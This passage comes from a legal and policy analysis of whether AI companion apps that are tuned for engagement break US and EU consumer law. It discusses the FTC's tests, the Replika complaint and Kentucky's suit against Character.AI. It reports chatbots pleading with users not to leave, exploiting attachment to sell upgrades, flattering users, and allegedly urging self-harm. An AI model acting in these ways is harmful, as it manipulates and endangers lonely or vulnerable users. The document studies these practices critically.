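The FTC can define the practice more narrowly. In its 1984 rule on consumer credit, it judged contract clauses one at a time. It banned clauses in which borrowers gave up their legal defences in advance, but allowed those that made them pay the lender's legal fees, because a ban would have done more harm than good. It could likewise challenge a single feature of a companion app, such as pleading with users who say goodbye. The maker could then defend that feature only by the benefits it adds, not by the comfort users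 get from the rest of the app.

However, a narrower case makes the injury harder to prove. If the FTC challenges only the app's pleading with users, it must show that the pleading itself hurt people, and the company's own tests may be the only good evidence. The FTC can rely on any harm the app does if it challenges the whole app, but it must then weigh that harm against all the app's benefits.

### Deception

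The FTC can also bring a case for deception, and it explained its approach in a separate Deception Policy Statement (FTC, 1983). As Fair summarises the test, advertising is deceptive if a false statement or omission would probably mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision to buy or use the product. The FTC does not have to prove actual injury. Beales explains that it also doesn't weigh benefits, because it presumes that a material falsehood has hardly any.

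Deception is usually easier to prove than unfairness when a company has made a false claim. If a company advertised its companion as good for mental health while its own tests showed the opposite, the FTC would not need to count the users who got worse. Deception is harder to prove when a companion tells a user "I'll miss you," because most adults know they are talking to software and may not take the words as a factual claim. Beales warns against straining to find an implied claim that the seller never made, because doing so lets the agency avoid asking about benefits, and that warning seems apt here. If the real objection to such a plea is that it keeps people online to their detriment, unfairness is the more honest ground for a case.

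### The worked case under Section 5

The invented app pleads with its million adult users when they say goodbye, and one in 1,000 of them deteriorates seriously.

A serious decline in mental health is harm to health, so the caution about emotional harm should not defeat the case. The injury can also be substantial even if it is rare. In *International Harvester*, the accident rate was below 0.001%, but the FTC found the injury substantial because the accidents were so severe. The app's rate is 0.1%, at least a hundred times higher, though the two figures may not cover the same length of time. Causation is harder to establish, as it is under Article 5. An excess of 500 cases over the background rate would still be substantial, but without any excess, the FTC would have no injury to act on.

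Avoidability is probably the hardest condition for the FTC to meet. The users are adults who can see the pleading and delete the app. The maker could also point to rival companions that don't plead, if there are any. The FTC would reply that users could not have known about the tuning before they became attached. The app's logs would help to settle this. If the people who deteriorated had repeatedly tried to leave and stayed because the companion pleaded with them, it would be difficult to call their injury reasonably avoidable, but if they rarely tried to leave, the pleading was not much of an obstacle.

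Suppose the app did cause 500 cases. For each case, about 2,000 other users did not deteriorate. Those 2,000 people each spent 91 extra hours a year with the companion, or roughly 180,000 hours in total, and most say they are glad of it. The FTC has no set way to weigh hours of pleasant conversation against a serious illness. Beales accepts that such comparisons are difficult but thinks the agency should address them openly. The maker would have a reasonable defence against a claim that the app as a whole is unfair.

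The balance changes if the FTC challenges only the app's pleas for users to stay. People who value the app may not value the pleas, and a plain goodbye would cost the maker little. The maker could also let users who enjoy the pleas switch them on. The FTC would then have a good argument on benefits, but it would need evidence that the pleas, rather than the app in general, caused the excess cases.

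### The 6(b) inquiry

On 11 September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, its parent Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it compel companies to provide information for a study without bringing a case. The orders ask how each company:

- makes money from user engagement
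- processes what users write and generates replies
- develops and approves characters
- tests and monitors for negative effects, before and after launch
- reduces those effects, particularly for children
- informs users and parents about features and risks
- enforces its own rules, including age limits
- uses or shares personal information from conversations.

The question about engagement could be the most useful for judging these designs. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, says the orders demand detailed data on user engagement and internal governance. The answers might show which companies reward their models for longer sessions, as Chai did for longer conversations, and whether anyone checked what happened to the users. The study does not cover Chai or Replika's maker.

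The inquiry is mainly about minors rather than adults who struggle to log off. The FTC wants to know how the companies limit use by children and teenagers and comply with the federal rule on children's online privacy. Many of its questions cover all users, so it may also learn a good deal about adults.

The commissioners voted 3–0 to issue the orders. The vote was less bipartisan than it sounds because the agency was without two Democratic appointees, whom President Trump had removed earlier that year, as Lennett (2025) reported in *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*. Commissioners Melissa Holyoak and Mark Meador also issued separate statements, which express their own views, not agency findings.

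The inquiry does not determine whether companion designs are lawful. The FTC says that 6(b) studies have no specific law-enforcement purpose, and it did not accuse any of the seven companies of breaking the law. If the companies' answers revealed a likely violation, the FTC would still have to open an investigation and prove either deception or all three conditions of the unfairness test.

An inquiry of this kind can also take years, DLA Piper notes, because staff must collect and review the material, write a report and get the commissioners' approval to publish it. Some are faster, and *FTC Issues Staff Report on AI Partnerships & Investments Study* (FTC, 2025) announced the results of a study of cloud companies and AI developers that had begun only the year before. By early December 2026, almost fifteen months after the companion orders, the agency appeared to have published no report and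 brought no case from them. Some of what it asked about had already changed. Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots in 2025 (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*), and its maker has since filed for bankruptcy.

### The FTC's present course on AI

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told the FTC to review earlier investigations and orders for theories of liability that "unduly burden AI innovation". According to a 2026 alert from the law firm Holland & Knight, the agency has since cut back on cases about what AI products can do, but still pursues companies that make false claims about them.

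The main example of the FTC's retreat is its reversal on Rytr, a writing tool that could generate customer reviews. Under the previous administration, the FTC alleged that Rytr had acted unfairly by offering a service that could produce large numbers of false reviews, and the company agreed to an order to stop offering it. In December 2025 the agency set that order aside, concluding that the complaint had not described a violation of Section 5. The complaint relied on what customers might do with the tool, and did not allege that Rytr had produced deceptive material itself or had reason to know that customers would break the law.

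This reasoning doesn't protect a companion that pleads, because the company's own product puts pressure on its customers, whereas Rytr's customers would have done the deceiving. The set-aside still matters because of how the FTC treated innovation. The unfairness test already counts the burden of a remedy, and an agency that gives great weight to innovation will more often find that an AI product's benefits outweigh its harm. This is another reason a case against one feature would be easier to bring than one against companion apps in general.

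False claims about AI remain risky for companies. In August, the FTC (2026) finalised orders against Cox Media Group and two smaller firms, which agreed to pay $930,000 in total over an advertising service called "Active Listening". According to the FTC, the firms claimed to target advertisements using conversations picked up by people's devices, but were reselling email lists. The case involved no psychological harm and no difficult judgment about benefits.

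A policy statement that the FTC proposed on 1 July 2026 could apply more directly to companion design. SAN's *FTC takes aim at AI bias* quotes the FTC's argument that consumers have "a reasonable expectation that AI systems aim to give truthful and accurate outputs". On this view, a company may be deceiving people if it steers a system towards other objectives without telling them. National Law Review reports that a disclosure buried in the terms of service would not be enough, and that disclosures would need to be more prominent and persistent the further the product departed from what users expect.

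The agency is concerned about ideological bias and state laws that it thinks encourage it, and the published summaries do not mention engagement. The same argument could also apply to sycophancy. If a company trains its chatbot to agree with users because agreement keeps them subscribed, it is pursuing an undisclosed objective at the expense of accuracy. The argument would be stronger against a general assistant such as ChatGPT, which people expect to be accurate, than against a fictional girlfriend on Replika, whose users presumably accept some exaggeration. The FTC's statement was only a proposal open to public comment, and the agency has not said that it would interpret the statement this way.

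The FTC has also been investigating the large AI laboratories. An agency spokesperson confirmed the investigation on 30 September 2026 (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). A person with knowledge of it told reporters that the agency would examine unfair and deceptive practices, and probably the harm that rogue AI systems might do to consumers (The Indian Express, *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*). In October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

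The investigation does not appear to cover companions. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the subpoenas seek documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. The marketing materials might include claims about emotional support, but none of these accounts mentions companion chatbots or emotional dependence. The scope could widen, since Section 5 covers both subjects and the agency has not published the investigation's terms.

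Most of the FTC's consumer work that autumn dealt with familiar issues. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Blog Updates* (2026) describes a suit against the retailer Dollar General over shelf prices and another against Toast over alleged hidden fees and subscription practices. Crowell & Moring also reported that in November five more states joined the agency's case against the telehealth company Hims and Hers, which concerns health data, billing and obstacles to cancelling. An agency with these priorities might well act against a companion app that made it difficult to cancel a subscription, but it has shown less interest in one that makes it difficult to end a conversation.

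## The view that existing law already forbids these designs

Many consumer groups, child-safety groups and state attorneys general think the law already covers harmful companion apps and regulators only need to enforce it. Poliverso's *Attorneys General To AI Chatbot Companies* quotes an open letter in which attorneys general told chatbot makers, including Chai and Replika's maker Luka, that conduct that is unlawful for a human is not excusable just because a machine does it. A salesman who befriended lonely customers, remembered their troubles and begged them to stay whenever they got up to leave would invite a complaint, and supporters of this view see no reason to treat software differently.

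Their argument has five premises:

1. The product exploits loneliness and attachment.
2. The company knows this, or should know it.
3. The design changes what people do, so that they stay longer, disclose more or pay more than they otherwise would.
4. Serious harm to some of them is foreseeable.
5. The company could have prevented much of that harm with safeguards it didn't use.

These premises fit the existing tests fairly well. Under Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, exploiting attachment would be the manipulative technique, and the extra time or money would be evidence of distorted behaviour. A broad reading can draw on the European Commission's guidelines, which don't require that anyone intended the manipulation or that the user failed to notice it. Under Section 5 of the FTC Act, attachment makes the injury hard to avoid, and a cheap safeguard suggests that the harmful feature has few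 benefits of its own. Neither test formally requires the company to have known of the danger, but knowledge weakens its defences under both.

One gap remains even if all five premises are true: a change in behaviour doesn't prove the impaired decision that Article 5(1)(a) also requires.

### The complaint about Replika

On 28 January 2025 three advocacy groups, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project, asked the FTC to investigate Luka. Their complaint is 67 pages long, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*. Encode, which campaigns on AI policy for young people, says the complaint alleges deceptive and unfair practices, and calls Replika a platform "engineered to exploit users for their time, money, and personal data".

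The advertising allegations fit existing law most easily. According to Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People's Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* (2025), the complaint alleges that Luka promised therapeutic benefits without clinical validation, misstated scientific research and invented testimonials, some of which displayed real people's social media handles. It also alleges that several advertisements targeted teenagers, although Replika is nominally for adults. If the groups are right, this is ordinary deception, and the FTC could act without showing that any user became dependent.

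The groups also allege that the design itself is deceptive because Replika's human-like features "deceive users into developing unhealthy attachments" to a commercial product. Chow (2025), in *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint*, describes chatbots with invented family histories and a diary of supposed thoughts and feelings, and advertisements boasting that users forget they are talking to an AI. This allegation is harder to establish, because an adult who installs an app sold as an AI companion presumably knows what it is. Supporters could answer that she may know it is software and still not realise that its displays of affection are meant to sell her something.

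Two alleged sales techniques support that answer. In one, the companion sends a blurred "romantic" image, and a user who clicks on it gets an offer to buy the premium version. In the other, it suggests upgrading during emotionally or sexually charged parts of a conversation. Both use the user's attachment to get money at a particular moment, much like the dark patterns the FTC has challenged. Unfairness seems a better ground for challenging them than deception, because they don't depend on a false statement.

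The complaint claims financial, social and mental-health injuries, including addiction, anxiety offline and the displacement of human relationships, and describes young and neurodivergent people as especially at risk. The FTC could most easily measure the financial injuries. For the others, Chow cites research on Replika, including a 2023 study in which users became attached in as little as two weeks to chatbots that gave them "presents" and started conversations about confessing love. This is evidence that the design produces attachment quickly, but it doesn't show how often the attachment does serious harm. Chow adds that studies also found such apps could be supportive.

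Replika did not respond to Chow's requests for comment, and there is no public sign that the FTC has acted on the complaint. The agency's inquiry into AI companions that September did not include Luka. Andrew Ferguson, who had just become head of the agency when the groups filed, was unlikely to support their complaint. In a 2024 statement on targeted advertising, he had warned against creating "categories of permitted and prohibited emotional responses".

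Italy's data protection authority acted faster. Mills reports that it fined Luka €5 million four months after the American complaint, for failings that included inadequate age checks and an insufficient legal basis for processing emotional data. The fine supports the claim that existing law can apply to companion apps, but it was based on privacy law and does not show that their emotional design is illegal.

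### Kentucky's suit against Character Technologies

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character.AI's maker and its two founders on 8 January 2026, in what Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes as the first case of its kind by a state. The complaint, Kentucky Attorney General's *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026), has five counts:

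- unfair, false, misleading or deceptive practices under the Kentucky Consumer Protection Act
- unfair collection and exploitation of children's data under the same Act
- violation of the Kentucky Consumer Data Protection Act, which had taken effect a week earlier
- violation of other state privacy protections
- unjust enrichment, meaning profits that the defendants should not be allowed to keep.

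Kentucky is asking the court to prohibit the practices, make the defendants give up their profits, and make them pay $2,000 for each wilful violation. The state calls Character.AI defective but makes no product-liability claim.

The first count matters most for engagement design. Kentucky alleges that the company's practices are "immoral, unethical, oppressive, or unscrupulous", wording that closely resembles the ethical factor the FTC abandoned as a separate ground for unfairness in 1980. If the Kentucky court accepts that standard, the state could rely on moral objections that the FTC can't use. Supporters of this view may therefore have better prospects in state courts than at the FTC. The complaint also alleges substantial harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid, so the state has prepared for a stricter test.

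#### The design

Kentucky alleges that the company built its characters to attract children in a way that "prioritizes engagement over child wellbeing". Some of them imitate figures from children's programmes such as *Bluey*. They talk like people and may insist that they are real, contradicting the disclaimer on the screen. According to the complaint, the company also collects engagement metrics and emotional disclosures to improve its model, and until late 2025 it checked age only by asking for a date of birth.

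The January text doesn't allege that the company trained its chatbots to prolong sessions, as Chai has described doing, although the state had blacked out many passages. The state mostly objects to a product that seems human, is easy for children to use and has poor safeguards. A court could accept these objections without deciding whether tuning for engagement is unlawful.

Kentucky has to anticipate a Section 230 defence, which doesn't arise in Europe. Section 230 is a US federal statute that generally protects online services from liability for what their users post. The state argues that it doesn't apply because a chatbot's replies come from the company's own model rather than from another user.

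#### What the founders knew

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas had worked at Google on LaMDA, a conversational system that Google decided not to release at the time, citing safety concerns. In a 2023 interview quoted in the complaint, Shazeer said that large companies worry about products that "can say anything", and that he wanted to "launch as fast as we can". Earlier that year he had said that Character.AI would be very helpful to "people who are lonely or depressed".

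These remarks are good evidence that the founders expected lonely users and knew the technology carried some risk, but weaker evidence that they foresaw emotional dependence. A company can worry that its chatbot will say something offensive without considering that people might become too attached to it.

#### The safeguards

Character Technologies announced several protections on 22 October 2024, the day the mother of a 14-year-old who had killed himself sued the company, including a pop-up directing users who mentioned self-harm to a suicide helpline, a notice after an hour's use, and changes to the models that minors use. In 2025 it added reports showing parents how long their children spent with each character, and it later announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chats.

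Kentucky considers these measures late and easy to evade. A child could stop the parental reports, for example, by changing the email address on the account. The timing may be the most useful fact for the wider argument, because a company that could announce a one-hour notice on the day it was sued could presumably have introduced one earlier.

#### The transcripts

On 7 October 2026 Coleman filed an unredacted version. NDTV's *Character.AI Chatbots Called Users "Ugly", Encouraged Them To "Starve"*, a syndicated report, describes conversations that Kentucky says took place in 2025. In one, a chatbot allegedly insulted a user who was unhappy with their appearance and told them to starve themselves. In another, it allegedly encouraged a user who was thinking about self-harm. A third user reported that a chatbot had told them to throw themselves off a bridge. The filing alleges that some users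 in such conversations were children, but it doesn't give everyone's age, and it is unclear how the conversations came about.

If the transcripts are accurate, they show a very dangerous product, but they are much weaker evidence about engagement tuning. It is hard to see how a company would keep customers with a chatbot that calls them ugly. More likely, the filters failed or the chatbot played a cruel character too faithfully. The allegation closer to engagement design, which Kentucky repeats from the mother's lawsuit, is that a chatbot encouraged her son to be involved only with it.

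The company did not immediately comment on the new filing, though it has said that it prioritises users' safety. Oberoi (2026) could not reproduce the behaviour in an October 2026 test, reported in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*. One reporter's test is weak evidence of what happened in 2025, because the company had changed the product in the meantime.

The case was still unresolved when Kentucky filed the unredacted version, and Character.AI went into bankruptcy the same month. Bankruptcy doesn't generally stop a state from pursuing a suit like this, but it limits how the state can collect any money it wins. The case may matter more as a model for other states. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) suggested in May that the case, together with other state and federal inquiries, could signal a new wave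 of enforcement.

### Other cases

The clearest state cases about engagement design concern social media. In 2024 Coleman sued TikTok, as did more than a dozen other attorneys general. WKYU's *AG Coleman sues TikTok* (2024) reports that his complaint names endless scrolling, push notifications and a highly personalised feed as features that encourage excessive use. The complaint also relies on internal documents that allegedly show TikTok knew its safety tools did little to reduce young people's screen time. TikTok called the states' accusations misleading. Similar documents from a companion company would greatly strengthen the argument, because they would show what the company measured and what it did with the results.

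The FTC has also acted against the makers of NGL, an anonymous messaging app. It alleged that they sent users fake messages that seemed to come from real people, then sold subscriptions by falsely promising to reveal the senders. Replika's alleged use of blurred images relies on a similar curiosity, but Replika's users know that the companion sent the picture, whereas NGL's users allegedly thought a real person had written to them.

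Most other action against companion companies depends on different law:

- In June 2025 a coalition of consumer, privacy and labour groups asked for an investigation into Character.AI and Meta AI Studio. Consumer Federation of America's *Mental Health Chatbot Complaint* (2025) alleges unfair and deceptive practices and the unlicensed practice of medicine.
- Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies in May 2026 over a chatbot that allegedly claimed to be a licensed doctor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026).
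- Texas began investigating Character.AI in December 2024 under laws on children's privacy and parental controls, as Futurism's *Texas Attorney General Investigating Google-Backed AI Startup* reported.

A company could lose all three of these disputes and still optimize its companion for longer sessions. It would only have to stop the chatbot from posing as a doctor or therapist and handle children's data properly.

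### From children to ordinary adults

The weakest step in the argument is inferring a prohibition that covers everyone from foreseeable harm to some users. Most of the serious harm documented in these complaints happened to minors or people in crisis, but the claim is that the designs are unlawful for ordinary adults too.

Some of the evidence about children even suggests that adults are at less risk. WKMS's *Kentucky AG's lawsuit says AI company 'preys' on youth* (2026) quotes the state's allegation that Character.AI exploits "children's inability to distinguish between real and artificial" friends. To support this, Kentucky cites a health advisory in which the American Psychological Association says that adolescents are less likely than adults to question what a chatbot tells them. If so, adults are better protected by their own judgment. Much of what Kentucky says was missing consists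 of age checks and parental controls, which would do nothing for adults.

Kentucky's usage figures also suggest that most people are not hooked. According to the complaint, Character.AI has over 20 million monthly users, who chat for more than 2 billion minutes a month, an average of about 100 minutes each. The two hours a day reported from the bankruptcy filings probably reflects a smaller, more committed group.

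Supporters can reasonably reply that neither Article 5 nor Section 5 requires harm to most users, and that a company often can't tell which of its adult users are in crisis. If it sends the same emotional appeals to everyone, it should expect some to reach people who can't cope with them. This is a good argument for safeguards that work without knowing who is vulnerable, such as letting people leave when they say goodbye, but a less convincing one for treating a warm or absorbing companion as unlawful in itself.

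The hypothetical app has only adult users, so the argument can't rely on evidence about children. It still lacks evidence that the app's pleas made anyone seriously ill. Kentucky's allegations don't provide this, because they are mostly about children and harmful content. The Replika complaint is closer, since it concerns an app for adults that allegedly uses attachment to sell subscriptions, but it contains much less evidence of serious harm.

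## The view that the legal thresholds are not met

People who defend companion apps mostly accept that some users have come to harm. But they deny that existing law forbids the designs, and many add that it shouldn't. Companies take this position, along with free-speech groups, market-liberal think tanks and some adults who value their AI companions. Their arguments are largely independent of one another, so a company could lose on one and still win on another.

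### Reading the bans narrowly

Breaches of Article 5 of the AI Act carry heavy fines, so companies need to know in advance what counts as one. On this argument, a term as vague as "significant harm" should cover only clear cases. The Future of Privacy Forum, which describes the ban without campaigning for either side, calls the threshold high and parts of it highly subjective. It reads the European Commission's guidelines as excluding from the ban any system that appeals to emotions but is transparent and gives accurate information. A companion that makes clear it is software and then tells the user it enjoyed the conversation might fit that description.

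Some critics of the industry also think the ban is weak, but regret that it is. Krook (2025), a researcher at the University of Antwerp, concludes that the Act is unlikely to prevent the harms of prolonged conversations with chatbots. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, calls the Act's safeguards against manipulation and dependency "feeble". However, Krook treats the Act as still unfinished, and the Commission's later guidelines explicitly include addiction-like behaviour that takes time to do damage.

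The main reply is that a narrow reading can't add conditions that the legislators left out. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the legislators extended the ban to systems that distort behaviour even when that isn't their objective. A court could still insist on strong evidence of serious harm, but it couldn't clear a company merely because nobody there meant to manipulate anyone.

In the United States, the argument rests on the limits of Section 5 of the FTC Act rather than on fines, since a first violation usually brings none. On 16 January 2025, the FTC announced that it had sent the Department of Justice a complaint against Snap over alleged risks and harms to young users from My AI, the chatbot in Snapchat (*Statement of the Federal Trade Commission*, 2025). In *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), Ferguson objected that the complaint misapplied Section 5 and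 conflicted with the First Amendment, but he gave no detailed reasons because the complaint was not public. Snap objected that the FTC had failed to identify "any tangible harm", as quoted in PYMNTS's *Divided FTC Refers Complaint Against Snap’s AI Chatbot to Justice Department*.

The obvious reply to Snap is that Section 5 also covers practices likely to cause injury. Without seeing the complaint, outsiders couldn't tell whether the FTC had good evidence of likely injury. Ferguson had opposed this complaint, but he evidently thought the subject deserved study, since he was chairman by September, when the agency included Snap in its inquiry into companions.

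### Pleasing customers as ordinary commerce

Most businesses try to make customers want to come back, usually by offering something they like. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI applies this reasoning to chatbots, saying its goals are "aligned with yours" because people who find ChatGPT helpful will keep subscribing. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says the harms of chatbots are often vague. It objects to officials making subjective judgments about which products are beneficial enough to sell.

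OpenAI's argument works well for someone who wants help with a lab result, but less well for companionship. A companion's user may return every day because the product is useful or because she feels unable to stay away. OpenAI tracks whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly and treats this as a sign of usefulness, but return rates alone don't show why people come back.

Critics also doubt that competition will correct harmful designs. Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026), a proposal to regulate companions as a public-health matter, argues that a company with a safer, less addictive product loses users to its rivals. Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chats for minors offers some support, since SiliconANGLE (2025) expected the company to lose about 10% of its 20 million users as a result. But that safeguard removed a whole group of customers from the main product. In Chai's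 experiments, the reward that lengthened conversations most helped retention least, so a companion that says goodnight instead of prolonging the conversation might lose fewer customers than Brookings fears.

### Novels, games and pets

Defenders often compare companions with older entertainment. In *Interview with Character.AI CEO Karan Anand*, the chief executive describes the company as a child of Roblox, TikTok and Wattpad, which host games, short videos and amateur fiction. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, develops the comparison in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). FIRE supported Character.AI's maker in the lawsuit over the suicide of the 14-year-old who had been talking to a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. It likens these conversations to reading choose-your-own-adventure fan fiction or talking to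 an actor dressed as the character.

The brief also cites a 2025 ruling in a suit against the game maker Activision Blizzard. The plaintiffs argued that the defendants could have fixed defective features without changing any content. The judge compared this to claiming that an order forbidding authors to end chapters on cliffhangers would leave the content unchanged, because only the chapter headings would move. By this reasoning, if a cliffhanger is lawful, so is a chatbot that makes people want to continue.

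A cliffhanger is the same for every reader, though, and the author doesn't see who puts the book down. A companion can respond when a particular user says goodnight, and it can mention the bereavement she told it about last week. If the company trains it on what keeps people talking, the appeals that work will become more common. A user who leaves a pleading companion may also feel that she is hurting someone, rather than just the curiosity a cliffhanger leaves.

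Pets are a better comparison in that respect. A dog can make its owner feel guilty for going out, and people grieve for dogs, but hardly anyone considers the breeder a manipulator. Breeders have selected for appealing animals over many generations, but they don't receive a record of each owner's evenings and adjust the dog's behavior to keep the owner at home.

Online games are even closer to AI companions, because they respond to players and their makers can use data on how people play to change them. Companions therefore differ from games partly in degree. The difference shrinks when a game's characters address the player personally, remember what she has told them about her life, and use it to keep her playing.

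FIRE's costumed actor is probably the best comparison, since he can also answer, remember and adapt, but it doesn't help the companies much. If he begged lonely customers to buy another hour whenever they tried to leave, regulators would ask about his sales methods, as the FTC did with the Arthur Murray dance studios. A companion with these abilities does seem different in kind from a novel, because it deals with one person and can act on what she does. Anand himself told CNN (2025) that AI entertainment is "definitely nothing like what TV used to be". A companion is less clearly different from a paid personal service, which consumer law already covers.

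None of this proves that companions are unlawful. Personal attention can be kind as well as manipulative, and a regulator still needs evidence of harm. But the comparison with fiction isn't enough to show that companions are lawful.

### Adults who know and can stop

FIRE's *The case for treating adults as adults* responds to lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT caused delusions and emotional trauma in adults. FIRE argues that a person decides what to ask, what to keep and what to do with the answers. It says that if the suits succeed, developers will have to remove anything that might upset their most vulnerable users, and every adult will be treated as if "on suicide watch". It accepts that words can harm adults but denies that courts or lawmakers should address every such harm.

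*Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots* reports that many people benefit from the connection companions offer, though it recognises that firms may exploit these relationships. The libertarian magazine *Reason* (2026) similarly argues that teenagers may have good reasons to want a friendly conversation with a chatbot. A rule strict enough to protect the few users who deteriorate could take away something that most of the others value, although how much their approval should count is disputed.

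In remarks quoted by Futurism, Anand says the app makes it very clear that it offers role-play and entertainment, so users won't start a deep conversation assuming that the character is their actual companion. Yet the company has marketed the product as "AI that feels alive", according to Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. A disclaimer may stop most people from believing that the character is human, but it may not stop them from becoming attached, since people regularly cry over characters they know are fictional.

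FIRE mentions one reported case in which a man became convinced that ChatGPT was sentient and later took his own life. That case doesn't show what caused his death or how often adults lose track of what they are talking to, but it does show that adults don't always know. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several families suing Character.AI, argues in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) that the features behind emotional dependence also affect people over 18.

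The adult-choice argument helps a company more under Section 5 than under Article 5. Liability under Section 5 depends on whether users could reasonably have avoided the injury, while Article 5 can cover a technique that users recognise but can't resist. The argument is strongest if the company warned users before they became attached.

### Chatbot output as expression

The free-speech argument would limit liability even for some harm that a chatbot really caused. FIRE's brief sets it out in several steps:

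1. Putting words together into an intelligible message is speech.
2. The message reflects human choices, because developers select the training material and fine-tune the model, and users steer it with their prompts.
3. Interactivity doesn't remove constitutional protection, as the Supreme Court held for video games in 2011.
4. Courts have long refused to make speakers pay for an audience's reaction, since the threat of liability would leave only bland material.

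FIRE cites *Zamora*, a 1979 case, for the last step. A federal court in Florida rejected the claim that a broadcaster had a duty to protect a minor from becoming addicted to television violence, which he allegedly went on to imitate. A lawsuit over emotional dependence on a chatbot looks rather similar.

Character.AI's maker also relies on the audience's rights, arguing in a brief quoted by the National Constitution Center that people may receive speech "regardless of its source". The digital-rights group EFF warns that without such protection a government could ban chatbots that criticise it. NetChoice, a technology trade association, worries that legal uncertainty would deter investment.

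Matthew Bergman, a lawyer who founded the Social Media Victims Law Center, replies in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* that chatbot output isn't meant to communicate a person's thoughts. According to Mondaq, the judge in the lawsuit over the 14-year-old was likewise not convinced that chatbots speak to users the way people speak to one another through video game characters, and she left open whether the output was speech.

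The argument is also hard to reconcile with a free speech defence. A company that claimed a companion's pleas as its own protected speech would say that they express choices it made in training. But it might argue under Article 5 that the pleas were an incidental by-product that nobody chose. The company could avoid this conflict by relying only on its users' right to listen, though a user who has just said goodnight has arguably finished listening.

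Even if chatbot output is speech, its protection isn't absolute. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that the Supreme Court is moving towards a narrower view of the First Amendment, and cites a recent decision that upheld age checks on pornography sites. That decision supports age limits more than it supports restrictions on what adults may hear.

The speech argument causes regulators the most difficulty when they object to the words themselves. A companion's plea for the user to stay is easy to challenge as an unfair practice, because the product would lose little without it, but the plea consists entirely of words. In *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (Techdirt, 2026), Keith Fentonmiller argues more broadly that shaping a model's answers is a form of editing. He was criticising the FTC's proposal on AI accuracy, but a companion company could say the same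 about tuning a character's personality. In *Rising concerns over AI chatbots prompt legislative action*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute expects First Amendment challenges to the stricter chatbot laws to take years.

### Safeguards as mitigation or admission

OpenAI says its goal isn't to hold people's attention and that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that the product worked. In August 2025 it introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. It also said it had withdrawn an update that made the model too agreeable, had changed how it used feedback, and was working with doctors to improve responses to distress. It admitted that its GPT-4o model had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, though it called such cases rare.

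In the reminder shown in the announcement, OpenAI asks whether this is a good time for a break and offers two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", neither of which plainly ends the conversation. The company gave no figures on whether the reminders shortened sessions or helped anyone who was struggling to stop.

Character.AI went further for minors, announcing on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November. It also announced a two-hour daily limit until then and a new age-checking system. Meta announced controls that let parents block AI characters and see summaries of the topics their teenagers discuss with AI. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported doubts about the age checks, and Jain warned that suddenly cutting off dependent teenagers might affect them badly.

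Character.AI said that regulators had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". That question concerns the effects of the conversation itself, rather than the occasional vile message that a filter misses. Josh Golin, in Fairplay's *Statement on Character.AI’s Pledge to Prevent Kids from Using Its Chatbots* (2025), reads the company's pledge as recognition that relational chatbots are unsafe for minors. The company admitted less. It said it acted after considering reports and feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents, which is compatible with a decision motivated by caution, bad publicity or legal advice.

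A safeguard can count as both mitigation and evidence of a known risk, depending on when the harm happened. Under Article 5, appropriate measures help a provider from the time it adopts them. They don't excuse earlier harm, and announcing them may help show that the provider now understands the danger. American courts give companies more protection. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally bars plaintiffs from using a later safety measure to prove that a product was defective or its maker negligent, since companies would otherwise have a reason to leave dangerous products unchanged. The rule doesn't cover injuries that happen after the measure, so a company that knows of a risk and keeps the feature for adults can't rely on it for those injuries.

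Whether a safeguard is adequate depends on the risk it is supposed to reduce. An age limit would not protect the invented app's users, who are all adults, and a break reminder would help little if the companion then pleaded with them to ignore it. The maker would have a better defence if it removed the pleas, or turned them off by default, and checked whether fewer users deteriorated.

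## The view that harm thresholds are the wrong test

Some lawyers, consumer advocates and legislators would rather have rules about how companies build companion apps than argue about whether the apps do enough harm to break existing law. A regulator could enforce such rules without showing that anyone had become ill.

One conversation is enough to find out whether a companion pleads when someone says goodbye, but serious harm takes a long time to prove. Suppose that tuning the invented app doubled the rate of serious deterioration, from one user in 2,000 to one in 1,000. To detect that difference reliably, a trial would need about 47,000 people with the tuned version and as many without it (at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power). Researchers would have to follow them all for long enough to see who got worse, while everyone else carried on using the app.

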